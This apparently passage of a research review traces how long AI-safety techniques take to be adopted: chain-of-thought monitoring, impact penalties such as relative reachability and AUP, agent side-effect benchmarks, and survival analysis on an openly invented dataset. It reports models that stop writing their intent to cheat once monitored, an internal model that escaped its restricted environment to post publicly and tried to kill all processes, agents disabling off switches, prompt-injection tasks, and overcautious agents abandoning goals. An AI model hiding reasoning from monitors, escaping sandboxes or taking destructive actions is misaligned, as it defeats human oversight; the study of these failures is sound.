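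The researchers then tried to stop the cheating by subtracting reward whenever the monitor flagged the model's reasoning. A little of this training helped, but with more, the model kept cheating at a substantial rate and stopped writing down its intention to cheat, so the monitor no longer detected it. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to accept some misbehaviour they could have trained away, so that misbehaviour remains detectable. They called this a monitorability tax.

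Lanham had foreseen this risk in 2022, and her two uses of oversight differ in whether they create it. Scanning the reasoning doesn't push the model to change what it writes, as long as the results stay out of training, but rewarding approved reasoning does. Process supervision creates the same pressure whenever a step can be rewarded for looking sound.

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute, Redwood Research and other organisations published a joint paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. They called the chance to read this reasoning unique but fragile. They said monitoring would miss some misbehaviour, as every known method of oversight does, and recommended adding it to existing safety methods. They also asked developers to consider how training and design decisions would affect whether reasoning stayed readable.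 Other researchers could see from the paper that the competing companies with the models to monitor were interested, but this interest is not evidence that the method works, and the paper does not count as adoption under the adoption rule.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes two ways this readability could disappear. Developers could change the rewards used in training or adopt designs in which models reason in internal numerical states and write less down. The paper proposes a low-effort way to keep track, in which any capable language model grades reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes what is needed to reach the answer).

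The result on AQuA gives a reason to expect written reasoning to be informative. If a task is hard enough, a model cannot do it without writing, and the text becomes part of the computation. This is partly reassuring, since dangerous projects are often long and difficult. But as models improve, they can do harder tasks without writing. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore calls for tests of what dangerous things a model can do without a chain of thought. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and one based on monitoring would have to show that these unwritten abilities couldn't cause a catastrophe.

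### Use at OpenAI

By December 2025, OpenAI was publishing evaluations of how readable its models' reasoning was and how that changed with training and thinking time (*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, 2025). These evaluations were still research, but an OpenAI article on how far models can control their chains of thought lists monitoring as one of several layers of the company's safety approach, along with safety training, behavioural testing and code review by agents.

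The clearest statements about this kind of monitoring concern GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced the model's release with chain-of-thought monitoring that paralleled the company's internal procedures. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop it automatically. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described "universal monitoring of full trajectories including chains of thought" as part of the safeguards for internal development. Inside the company, the system pages people who can halt the work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

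Accidents seem to have strongly influenced the timing. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into a third party's systems. Among other measures, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and expanded monitoring. The long-running internal model whose access it suspended had also caused trouble. OpenAI reported in July that in one case the model wrote in its reasoning that it was getting around a security check. OpenAI replayed a small set of such incidents with a new monitor, which caught considerably more of them. The company judged all the incidents the monitor missed to be low severity.

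OpenAI describes the computing cost of monitoring all of Astra's external tool use as "significant", and warns that false alarms will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be asked to review the action, while a task running through the API stops. A company had little commercial reason to accept these drawbacks until its agents could do serious damage.

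Reading the reasoning is only part of the monitoring system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers, in order: probes of the model's internal activations, a model that reviews its behaviour, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. It also has a section on monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they do, which was the lesson of the March 2025 study.

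OpenAI adopted the method while models were becoming harder to monitor. It found Astra harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* examined two rough indicators of monitorability, how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. The paper predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

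In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. The difference may not be due entirely to better behaviour, because a less readable model would also draw fewer flags, to the extent that they depend on what it writes. Other tests do support OpenAI's view that Astra is better behaved.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of failure. The reasoning may omit relevant information, it may include it in a form nobody can follow, or the monitor may misjudge something stated clearly. Better monitors can help with the last two but can't recover information missing from the text, so the paper proposes training models to write informative reasoning. Its experiments improved monitorability even in models that had lost some of it, though it is still unknown whether the gains last through further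 training.

### Is it the same technique?

OpenAI's system closely matches the first use of oversight in Lanham's proposal. An automated tool reads the model's reasoning, looks for signs of behaviour people would not approve, and can stop the model and alert someone. The proposal's idea that a simpler model might watch a more capable one also reappeared in the March 2025 study.

The best reason to call current monitoring a different technique is that Lanham wanted developers to establish that reasoning was authentic before relying on it. Nobody has done that for a frontier model. Researchers have mostly moved to a less demanding standard, monitorability, which means that reading the text helps an observer identify what a model is doing or about to do. If a model copies its answer from a hint and then invents a derivation, its reasoning is unfaithful, but that doesn't hinder a monitor looking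 for sabotage. A chain of thought could also pass every test of faithfulness and still be too garbled for anyone to use.

The models have also changed. Lanham wrote about pretrained models that reasoned when prompted to. Reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, often with rewards for correct answers. One of her readers had warned that this kind of training would make the written reasoning less human. Her proposal also included fine-tuning on approved reasoning, which OpenAI now treats with great caution.

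Treating the authenticity condition as part of the technique seems too strict. It would mean that the technique had still not been adopted by December 2026, after four years and four months. Developers can use the condition to decide when to trust the monitor, but they can build and run one without meeting it, and Lanham described scanning a model's reasoning as a procedure in its own right. A team with a reasoning model and a copy of her post could have built something like OpenAI's monitor. The change from prompted to trained reasoning altered the monitored system more than the monitoring method, much as RLHF remained the same technique when it moved from Atari to language models.

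Training models to be easier to monitor is a separate technique with its own procedure. It aims to meet Lanham's second condition and is still at the research stage.

### The dated record of reasoning monitoring

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Lanham proposes externalised reasoning oversight | August 2022 |
| Anthropic's faithfulness tests | July 2023 |
| OpenAI releases o1 | September 2024 |
| Shallow review lists Anthropic's agenda as having no public outputs | December 2024 |
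| OpenAI's study of monitoring and penalised reasoning | March 2025 |
| Joint paper on monitorability | July 2025 |
| OpenAI documents monitoring of Astra's reasoning, internally and in release | September 2026 |

Monitoring a model's written reasoning was never dormant under the 24-month rule, since tests of faithfulness count as research on how well it would work. No gap in this research is longer than the 13 months between the February 2024 critique and the March 2025 study, and other work from 2024 shortens that gap.

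The lag from Lanham's post to the September 2026 statements is four years and one month. About half of that lag had passed before o1 came out. The figure is an upper limit because OpenAI was already monitoring reasoning internally when it described the practice and did not say when it had started. Someone who considers the 2025 method new would count from March 2025 instead and get a lag of about a year and a half.

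## Keeping agents from causing side effects

Monitoring an agent's reasoning can miss harm that the agent causes without thinking about it. Research on side effects deals with this kind of harm. A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require and that people would not want. The main technique for preventing side effects is an impact penalty, which reduces the agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent has disturbed its surroundings.

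Most of the work on impact penalties dates from 2018 to early 2021. When language models began to operate phones, websites and code repositories, researchers took up the problem again, but so far they have done much more to measure side effects than to penalise them.

### The vase in the way

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The reward depends only on the box, so the robot will probably knock the vase over if that is the quickest way. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list everything it shouldn't do.

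Amodei and colleagues thought a general solution was worth seeking because side effects are similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over furniture. The researchers also expected unplanned changes to be bad on average, since the existing state of a room may already reflect what people want.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sketched several approaches without working any of them out. The simplest was to penalise the distance between the present state of the world and its starting state, but an agent trained this way would resist all change, including changes made by people. Comparing the world with how it would look if the agent had been passive avoids this, but passivity is hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box isn't being passive in any useful sense. Another approach was to penalise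 an agent's influence, measured by how much information its actions carry about the future. By that measure, a button that cuts power to a million houses provides only one bit of influence, because the agent can either press it or not.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the problem into a small test. An agent on a grid gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. A box is in the way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, while a slightly longer route pushes it sideways, so the agent could still push it back. A second score, hidden from the agent, deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. Two standard learning agents learned to earn the visible reward well but did poorly on the hidden score. Leike and colleagues expected this because nothing in the agents' design dealt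 with side effects.

### Counting the states an agent can no longer reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty that another team could try. After each action, the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state to compare it with. The function $d$ measures how far the two differ, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much the difference matters. Their measure, relative reachability, is

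$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\ 0\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states and $R(s; x)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$. In the simplest version, $R$ is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. The penalty is then the share of states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

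Suppose the world has exactly four states, and the agent could reach all of them if it did nothing. Breaking a vase puts two of them out of reach, so $d = 2/4 = 0.5$. The direct route earns 1.0 and breaks the vase. A detour earns 0.8 and leaves every state reachable. If the agent pays the penalty once, it takes the detour only if

$$0.8 > 1.0 - 0.5\beta, \quad \text{or} \quad \beta > 0.4$$

A weight of 0.5 would therefore save the vase, but it would not stop the agent from doing equally irreversible damage when a task requires it. An agent told to make an omelette has to break eggs, and if the omelette is worth 1.0, a penalty of 0.25 still leaves the agent with a net reward of 0.75.

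Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to a particular state, usually the starting one. Once an agent has broken one vase, it can't return, so breaking 99 more adds nothing to the penalty. These methods also fail the box test, in which the agent can push a box sideways or into a corner. Pushing the box sideways and then back leaves the agent on the other side of the box, unable to return to the exact starting state, so both routes get the maximum penalty. Relative reachability gives the corner route a larger penalty because a box in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

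### Choosing the baseline

An impact penalty also needs a baseline, and the obvious choices encourage strange behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues built small test worlds to show this. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent gets a penalty when the customer eats the sushi, because nobody can undo that, so it learns to take the dish off the belt.

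If the baseline is the state the world would be in had the agent never acted, the sushi problem is solved but another appears. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the belt and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent is penalized for that deviation at every step, so once it has collected the reward, it can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

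Penalizing the agent repeatedly also changes the weight a designer needs. If the agent in the four-state example received the penalty of $0.5\beta$ on five steps instead of one, any weight above 0.08 would make it take the detour.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. An agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt is penalized for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and has no reason to put the vase back. But this baseline can miss delayed damage. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase falls, doing nothing would not stop it, so the baseline includes the fall. To catch such damage, the designer has to simulate what would happen next both with and without the action.

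Doing nothing can also be the most dangerous choice. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Relative reachability in its exact form compares every pair of states, which is impractical outside small grids. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced the states with a set of other goals that the agent might have had. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve them:

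$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$R$ is the task reward and $\lambda$ is the weight. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the future reward the agent could collect under goal $i$ by taking action $a$ now and then pursuing that goal as well as it could. $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. Suppose there are two goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and breaking a vase reduces one of them to 4. The penalty is then $(6/20)\lambda = 0.3\lambda$.

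The goals don't have to relate to what the designer wants. A broken vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and spilled paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor. Turner and colleagues generated the goals at random, and five were enough to keep the agent from pushing a crate into a corner.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. The penalty on gains matters when the agent is about to be switched off, because disabling the off switch makes the agent better able to achieve nearly every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. The 2019 paper tested off-switch disabling and four other behaviours on small grids.

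| Side effect to avoid | AUP | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Avoided | Avoided |
| Bumping into a person | Avoided | Avoided |
| Disabling the off switch | Avoided | Not avoided |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Avoided | Not avoided |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Avoided | Avoided |

The comparison is better evidence about the design choices than about the two measures. Relative reachability was tested with the older inaction baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their stepwise baseline and penalised gains too. Krakovna and colleagues found in a later version of their paper that both measures handled the sushi, vase and box worlds with the stepwise baseline. The AUP agent in the table also had a perfect model of its world. A version that learned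 without one disabled the off switch because it could not foresee a shutdown two steps away.

When the weight $\lambda$ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any other goal, and the fraction in the formula became exactly 1. This reduced the reward for finishing from 1 to $1 - \lambda$, which was less than the agent got for standing still.

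### From small grids to SafeLife

These grids had only dozens of states and one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. The fragile green patterns nearby are worth no points. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with how they would have looked if the agent had done nothing.

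Wainwright and Eckersley warned against using that score in training. It would be trivial to teach an agent to leave green cells alone, but that would not show it could avoid side effects nobody had listed. Their own penalty counted every cell that differed from its starting state, whatever its colour. It reduced side effects slightly in static levels, but at high weights the agents stopped completing their goals. In levels with spawners, which keep creating new cells at random, the agent tended to destroy the spawners to keep the board unchanged, much as the other agent had taken the sushi off the belt.

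In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (NeurIPS 2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied AUP to SafeLife, which has billions of states. They let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue that goal, then trained on the real task with the AUP penalty. The table compares it with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

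| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 11% higher |

This was the best evidence that an impact penalty could work outside a toy world without making the agent useless. Near the spawners, the simpler penalty on every changed cell usually left the agent with no reward. But on two of the still tasks, the simpler penalty prevented more side effects than AUP did, though the agent earned less reward. The tests also used the levels the agents had trained on, and results varied with the levels. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%.

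In the small grids, adding auxiliary goals had reduced side effects, but in SafeLife four or eight goals worked worse than one. Turner and colleagues suspected that one goal was enough because destroying patterns reduces the agent's ability to achieve most goals, but they could not explain why more goals made things worse.

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, called side effects an emerging topic that was attracting more attention. In October, *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also used SafeLife, because most earlier work had used simple grid environments. In the same month, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposed rewarding an agent for staying able to do later tasks in the same environment.

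### What the penalties could not do

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (January 2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans considered impact regularizers promising but identified open problems with the baseline, the measure and the weight.

On baselines, they argued that people sometimes want an agent to offset the effects of its own actions. For example, an agent that leaves the house to go shopping should close the front door, or the wind may knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the future broken vase when it opens the door, but gives it no credit for closing the door. No existing baseline allowed useful offsetting while preventing the harmful kind.

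The measures also treated all change as equally bad. Lindner and colleagues imagined an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It would choose a process that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. AUP could avoid this if a designer chose auxiliary goals that reflected which waste is harmful, but the designer would then again have to specify what people care about, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

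Penalising side effects could stop a capable agent from acting at all. In a complicated world, almost any action changes many details, such as the exact course of the weather. A simple agent can't predict these changes and isn't penalised for them. An agent that predicts them accurately would expect a large penalty for every action, so it would do nothing. Lowering the penalty's weight enough to make the agent act could also let real damage through. Designers often start with a high weight and reduce it until the agent behaves well, but the range of useful weights can be so narrow that one reduction takes the agent from inactive to unsafe.

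### The quiet years

The record has few entries after that critique. In June 2022, Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* presented AUP again, including the original gridworld work. The next dated work to develop the method came 47 months later, in May 2026. That gap is almost twice the 24 months needed to count as dormant, and longer than any in the records of debate, process supervision or reasoning monitoring. If restating earlier results does not count as substantive output, the gap began in January 2021 and lasted five years and four months.

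Other papers may have appeared in between. One paper would still leave a gap of at least 24 months on one side, so it would take two well-spaced papers to rule out dormancy.

Indirect evidence also suggests a loss of interest. Side effects are not among the eleven research areas in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. The 2026 paper that revived AUP cites no work on side effects published after 2021, although its authors had good reason to look for some.

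A likely cause is that the most capable AI systems of those years mostly produced text. Amodei and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that a system that only makes recommendations has limited ways to cause harm, while one that acts directly can do damage before anyone corrects it. The methods were also hard to transfer to chatbots. They needed a reward function, a list of states or learned values for other goals, and a clear way to do nothing, and a chatbot doesn't obviously have any of these.

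### Testing agents in real software

The problem returned once language models could act. *MobileSafetyBench* (2024) tests agents that control emulated Android phones with apps for tasks such as banking and social media. It names two main risks, deliberate misuse and negative side effects, and cites the 2016 paper for the second. An automatic evaluator reads the emulated phone's state to determine what the agent did. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), the benchmark has 250 tasks, 50 of which contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. A low safety score could therefore mean that an agent is careless, obeys malicious users or is easily tricked.

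The same survey describes OpenAgentSafety, which gives agents real command lines, browsers and messaging tools for 356 tasks. Even when the user's request was harmless, agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks where something could go wrong.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) built *BeSafe-Bench* to measure unintended harm, using 1,312 tasks in which nobody has bad intentions. They took ordinary tasks from existing simulators and had GPT-5 rewrite them so that an agent might cause one of nine kinds of harm along the way, such as leaking private data. Fixed rules and a model then judged whether the agent had finished the task and whether it had caused the harm. Only actual changes to the environment counted, so an agent that considered a risky action but didn't take it was rated safe. The table shows results for some of the 13 agents tested.

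| Setting | Agent | Finished safely | Finished unsafely | Failed safely | Failed unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | GPT-5 | 9.6% | 14.9% | 15.4% | 60.0% |
| Android phone | GPT-5 | 17.3% | 6.7% | 50.7% | 25.3% |
| Planning for a household robot | GPT-5 | 24.8% | 41.0% | 5.6% | 28.6% |
| Controlling a robot arm | OpenVLA-OFT | 35.2% | 21.7% | 17.8% | 25.4% |

The robot-arm result was the best among the 13 agents. GPT-5 finished about two-thirds of the household tasks but caused harm in most of those it finished. Its better safety on the phone is misleading because it usually failed before it could do anything dangerous. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so these rates are more useful for showing what the benchmark measures than for showing how current agents behave.

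Li and colleagues also checked when the harm occurred in the household tasks. One Qwen3-VL model met 74% of the safety conditions that applied at the end of a task but only 9% of those that applied during it. SafeLife compares the board only at the end of an episode, so a score like SafeLife's would miss much of the harm done during a task.

Agents can also be too cautious, as those with heavy impact penalties were. *MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gave models written business scenarios with two options, one of which met the goal but caused harm. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided harming people 96% of the time, but when the only harm was to cheap, replaceable objects, it still gave up the goal in 87% of cases. GPT-4o almost always met the goal in those cases but avoided harming people only 44% of the time. The models could recognise harm about as well as people when asked, so their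 difficulty was in judging how much each harm should count, which is also the difficulty in choosing the weight of an impact penalty.

### An unwanted post and a dangerous command

OpenAI gave real examples in its July 2026 report on the long-running internal model whose access it had suspended. In one, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it instead followed the contest's rules, which asked for results on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then posted the results publicly.

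OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. In terms of relative reachability, deleting the post could not restore the state in which nobody outside the company knew about the method.

In another case, closer to the 2016 vase example, some of the model's file searches had stalled, so it issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran. OpenAI classed this as low severity, but it had the same structure as the vase example, because the quickest way to clear the obstacle would also have shut down whatever else was running.

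Besides adding monitoring, OpenAI created tests based on the incidents, trained the model to better remember instructions over long tasks, and gave users better ways to inspect and stop its work. The company did not list an impact penalty among its remedies.

### Penalties on language-model agents

At least two research papers in 2026 did apply penalties to such agents. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP so that it no longer needs learned values for other goals. Several overseers, which can be weaker models, score each action the agent is considering. The penalty adds up how far their scores differ from their scores for a cautious default action $a_0$:

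$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|$$

Here $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$. The system picks the action that maximizes $U(s,a) - \lambda\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is the agent's own estimate of how useful the action is. This selection happens while the agent is working and does not change its training.

Overman and Bayati also found a way to set the weight, a problem Lindner and colleagues had listed as unsolved. The user chooses an acceptable rate of harm, and the weight rises after each harmful action and falls after each safe one. With a target of 5% and the step size used in the experiment, one harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and one safe action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions therefore cancel one harmful one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near one in 20.

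The researchers tested this on 300 real programming issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough, a medium and a minimal fix for each, and the minimal fix was the default. In about half the cases, the researchers had secretly told Sonnet to put a security flaw in the thorough fix. The scores came from ten reviews by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Rule for choosing a fix | Flawed fixes accepted | Issues solved |
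|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal fix | 0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Penalty, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The penalty kept the rate of harm close to the target, but with the 5% target it preserved only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points that separate the thorough fixes from the minimal ones. The method also requires feedback after each task on whether the chosen fix was harmful, which a developer often won't know. Overman and Bayati add that controlling an average rate is a poor defence against a rare catastrophe.

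*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) used a more direct penalty. It studied agents whose favours for one another sometimes damage the work of an absent team. Penalising harmful favours cut the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also did fewer favours overall, down from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the gain came from helping less. Telling agents which later errors their changes had caused seemed to work better, because they could keep helping but choose safer ways to do it.

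This penalty applies to a harm the researchers had identified in advance. Wainwright and Eckersley had ruled out such penalties in SafeLife, because an agent trained to avoid a named harm may still cause others. The penalty is a sensible fix for a known problem, but it isn't the general method that relative reachability and AUP were meant to provide.

### Whether the technique came back

The problem and its tests have clearly returned, but the technique has made only a small comeback. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly dealt with language-model agents' side effects at the evaluation stage. The other defences it describes mostly work from outside the model. For example, Progent gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, and POLAR blocks actions that would be hard to reverse. Like relative reachability, POLAR focuses on what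 can be undone, but it uses a rule instead of a penalty.

Overman and Bayati's method is the best evidence of a revival. It keeps AUP's central calculation, a weighted sum of absolute differences from a default action. But AUP measured what an agent would still be able to do after acting, while theirs measures how differently reviewers rate two options. A reviewer can rate a fix as suspicious even if it is easy to reverse. The method is close enough to count as a development of AUP, but nobody appears to have brought back relative reachability or trained a language-model agent with a general impact penalty.

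### The dated record of impact penalties

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* states the problem | June 2016 |
| Relative reachability proposed | June 2018 |
| AUP proposed | February 2019 |
| SafeLife released | December 2019 |
| AUP tested on SafeLife | June 2020 |
| Critique by Lindner and colleagues | January 2021 |
| AUP presented again in Turner's 2022 text | June 2022 |
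| *MobileSafetyBench* tests phone agents for side effects | October 2024 |
| *BeSafe-Bench* | March 2026 |
| Overman and Bayati adapt AUP to language-model agents | May 2026 |
| OpenAI reports unwanted actions by its own model | July 2026 |
| Adoption | None established |

Relative reachability was proposed in June 2018 and attainable utility preservation (AUP) in February 2019. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) is too early to serve as the proposal date for either, because it described the problem and only sketched solutions. By December 2026, relative reachability had gone eight years and six months without adoption, and AUP seven years and ten months.

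On this record, AUP was dormant from June 2022 to May 2026. A dataset that counted new benchmarks as a revival would put AUP's return in October 2024, 19 months too early. If Overman and Bayati's method is too different from AUP to count as a revival, AUP was still dormant in December 2026.

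## How unfinished cases change a lag estimate

Process supervision reached a released model in one year and eight months, reasoning monitoring in at most four years and one month, and RLHF in five years and five months under the strict rule. Debate, relative reachability and AUP have each gone more than seven years without adoption, so an average of the known lags would leave out the three longest waits.

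Medical researchers have the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a study. They handle it with survival analysis, which *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) introduces with examples from cancer studies. A case is right-censored if the event had not happened when observation ended, so only a lower bound on the time is known. Debate's lag is right-censored at eight years and seven months. Reasoning monitoring's lag is left-censored because only an upper bound is known.

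Counting how many cases have finished does not solve the problem, because it leaves out how long each case lasted. In a lung cancer trial that Clark and colleagues use as an example, 81% of patients who received only radiotherapy relapsed, compared with 69% of those who also received chemotherapy. The median time to relapse differed much more, at 232 days in the first group and 402 days in the second.

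### Ten invented techniques

The following dataset is invented. Developers have adopted five of the ten techniques, and the other five were still waiting when last observed.

| Technique | Years from proposal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Adopted |
| B | 2 | Adopted |
| C | 2 | Not yet adopted |
| D | 3 | Adopted |
| E | 4 | Not yet adopted |
| F | 5 | Adopted |
| G | 6 | Not yet adopted |
| H | 8 | Adopted |
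| I | 8 | Not yet adopted |
| J | 10 | Not yet adopted |

The quickest way to estimate the lag is to use only the adopted techniques. Their mean lag is 3.8 years and their median is 3. This estimate leaves out Technique J, which has already gone unadopted for more than three times as long as the median.

An analyst could include all ten by treating the other five as adopted on the last day of observation. The mean would then be 4.9 years, which is still too low because the real lag of each unfinished technique must be longer than the number used for it.

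Counting the unfinished techniques as failures gives an adoption rate of 50%. This treats C, which has had two years to be adopted, the same as J, which has had ten. The rate also does not measure lag, because it would be 50% whether the five adoptions had taken a month each or 20 years each.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimate, line by line

The standard solution is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, published in 1958. It uses each technique for as long as someone was observing it. Whenever an adoption happens, the calculation asks what fraction of the techniques still waiting at that age remained unadopted, then multiplies those fractions together:

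$$S(t_j) = S(t_{j-1}) \times \left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

$S(t_j)$ is the estimated share of techniques not yet adopted $t_j$ years after proposal, with $S(0) = 1$. At that age, $d_j$ is the number of adoptions and $n_j$ is the number at risk, meaning techniques still unadopted and under observation just before then.

| Years from proposal | At risk | Adopted | Calculation | Share not yet adopted |
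|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 (A) | 1 × 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 (B) | 0.90 × 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 (D) | 0.80 × 6/7 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 (F) | 0.69 × 4/5 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 (H) | 0.55 × 2/3 | 0.37 |

At one year, all ten techniques are at risk and developers adopt A. At two years, nine are at risk and developers adopt B. The nine include C, which was still unadopted at two years, when observation of it ended. Removing B and C leaves seven techniques at risk at three years.

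Developers then adopt D, and E leaves at four years without changing the estimate, because the share not yet adopted falls only when a technique is adopted. When an unfinished technique leaves, the number at risk falls, so the next adoption reduces the share by more. By eight years only H, I and J remain, and the adoption of H reduces the share from 0.55 to 0.37.

The median lag is eight years, the age at which the share of techniques not yet adopted first falls to 0.5 or below. That is more than double the median for the adopted techniques alone. The mean can't be calculated without guessing when, if ever, the remaining 37% will be adopted.

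The fraction $d_j/n_j$ in each row estimates the hazard, the rate at which techniques not yet adopted become adopted. It rises from 10% in the first row to 33% in the last, but this is poor evidence that older techniques are more likely to be adopted, because each figure depends on a single adoption and the last one covers a three-year interval.

If the hazard were the same at every age, there would be a simpler way to estimate the lag. The ten techniques had five adoptions in 49 years of combined waiting, so

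$$h = \frac{5}{49} \approx 0.10 \text{ per year}, \qquad \text{median lag} = \frac{\ln 2}{h} \approx 6.8 \text{ years}$$

Kaplan-Meier does not need the hazard to be constant as a technique ages, which is why its answer differs.

### Why leaving out unfinished cases shortens the lag

A technique with a one-year lag will have finished in almost any dataset, but one with a 12-year lag will have finished only if someone proposed it at least 12 years ago. The finished cases therefore include too high a proportion of short lags, even if every recorded date is correct.

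*Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz, 2024) demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated cases whose true median was 25. The simulation was designed to leave about 31% of the cases unfinished (censored). Dropping those cases gave a median of 22.1, while keeping them and using the Kaplan-Meier estimator gave 25.1. The error from dropping cases would usually be larger for alignment techniques, since far more of them are unfinished.

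Another way to understand the correction is to give each invented technique 10% of the total at the start. When C leaves, its 10% is split equally among the seven techniques that remain, so each has 11.4%. E's departure raises the remaining shares to 13.7%, and G's raises them to 18.3%. H's adoption therefore counts nearly twice as much as A's, because H also represents techniques that left earlier and might have had long lags.

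### How much ten cases can show

The eight-year median depends heavily on individual techniques. If H had still been waiting at eight years, the share would never have fallen below 55%, and there would be no median to report. If developers had adopted G at six years, the median would be six.

A standard formula for the uncertainty in a Kaplan-Meier estimate is

$$\text{standard error} = S(t)\sqrt{\sum_{t_j \le t} \frac{d_j}{n_j(n_j - d_j)}}$$

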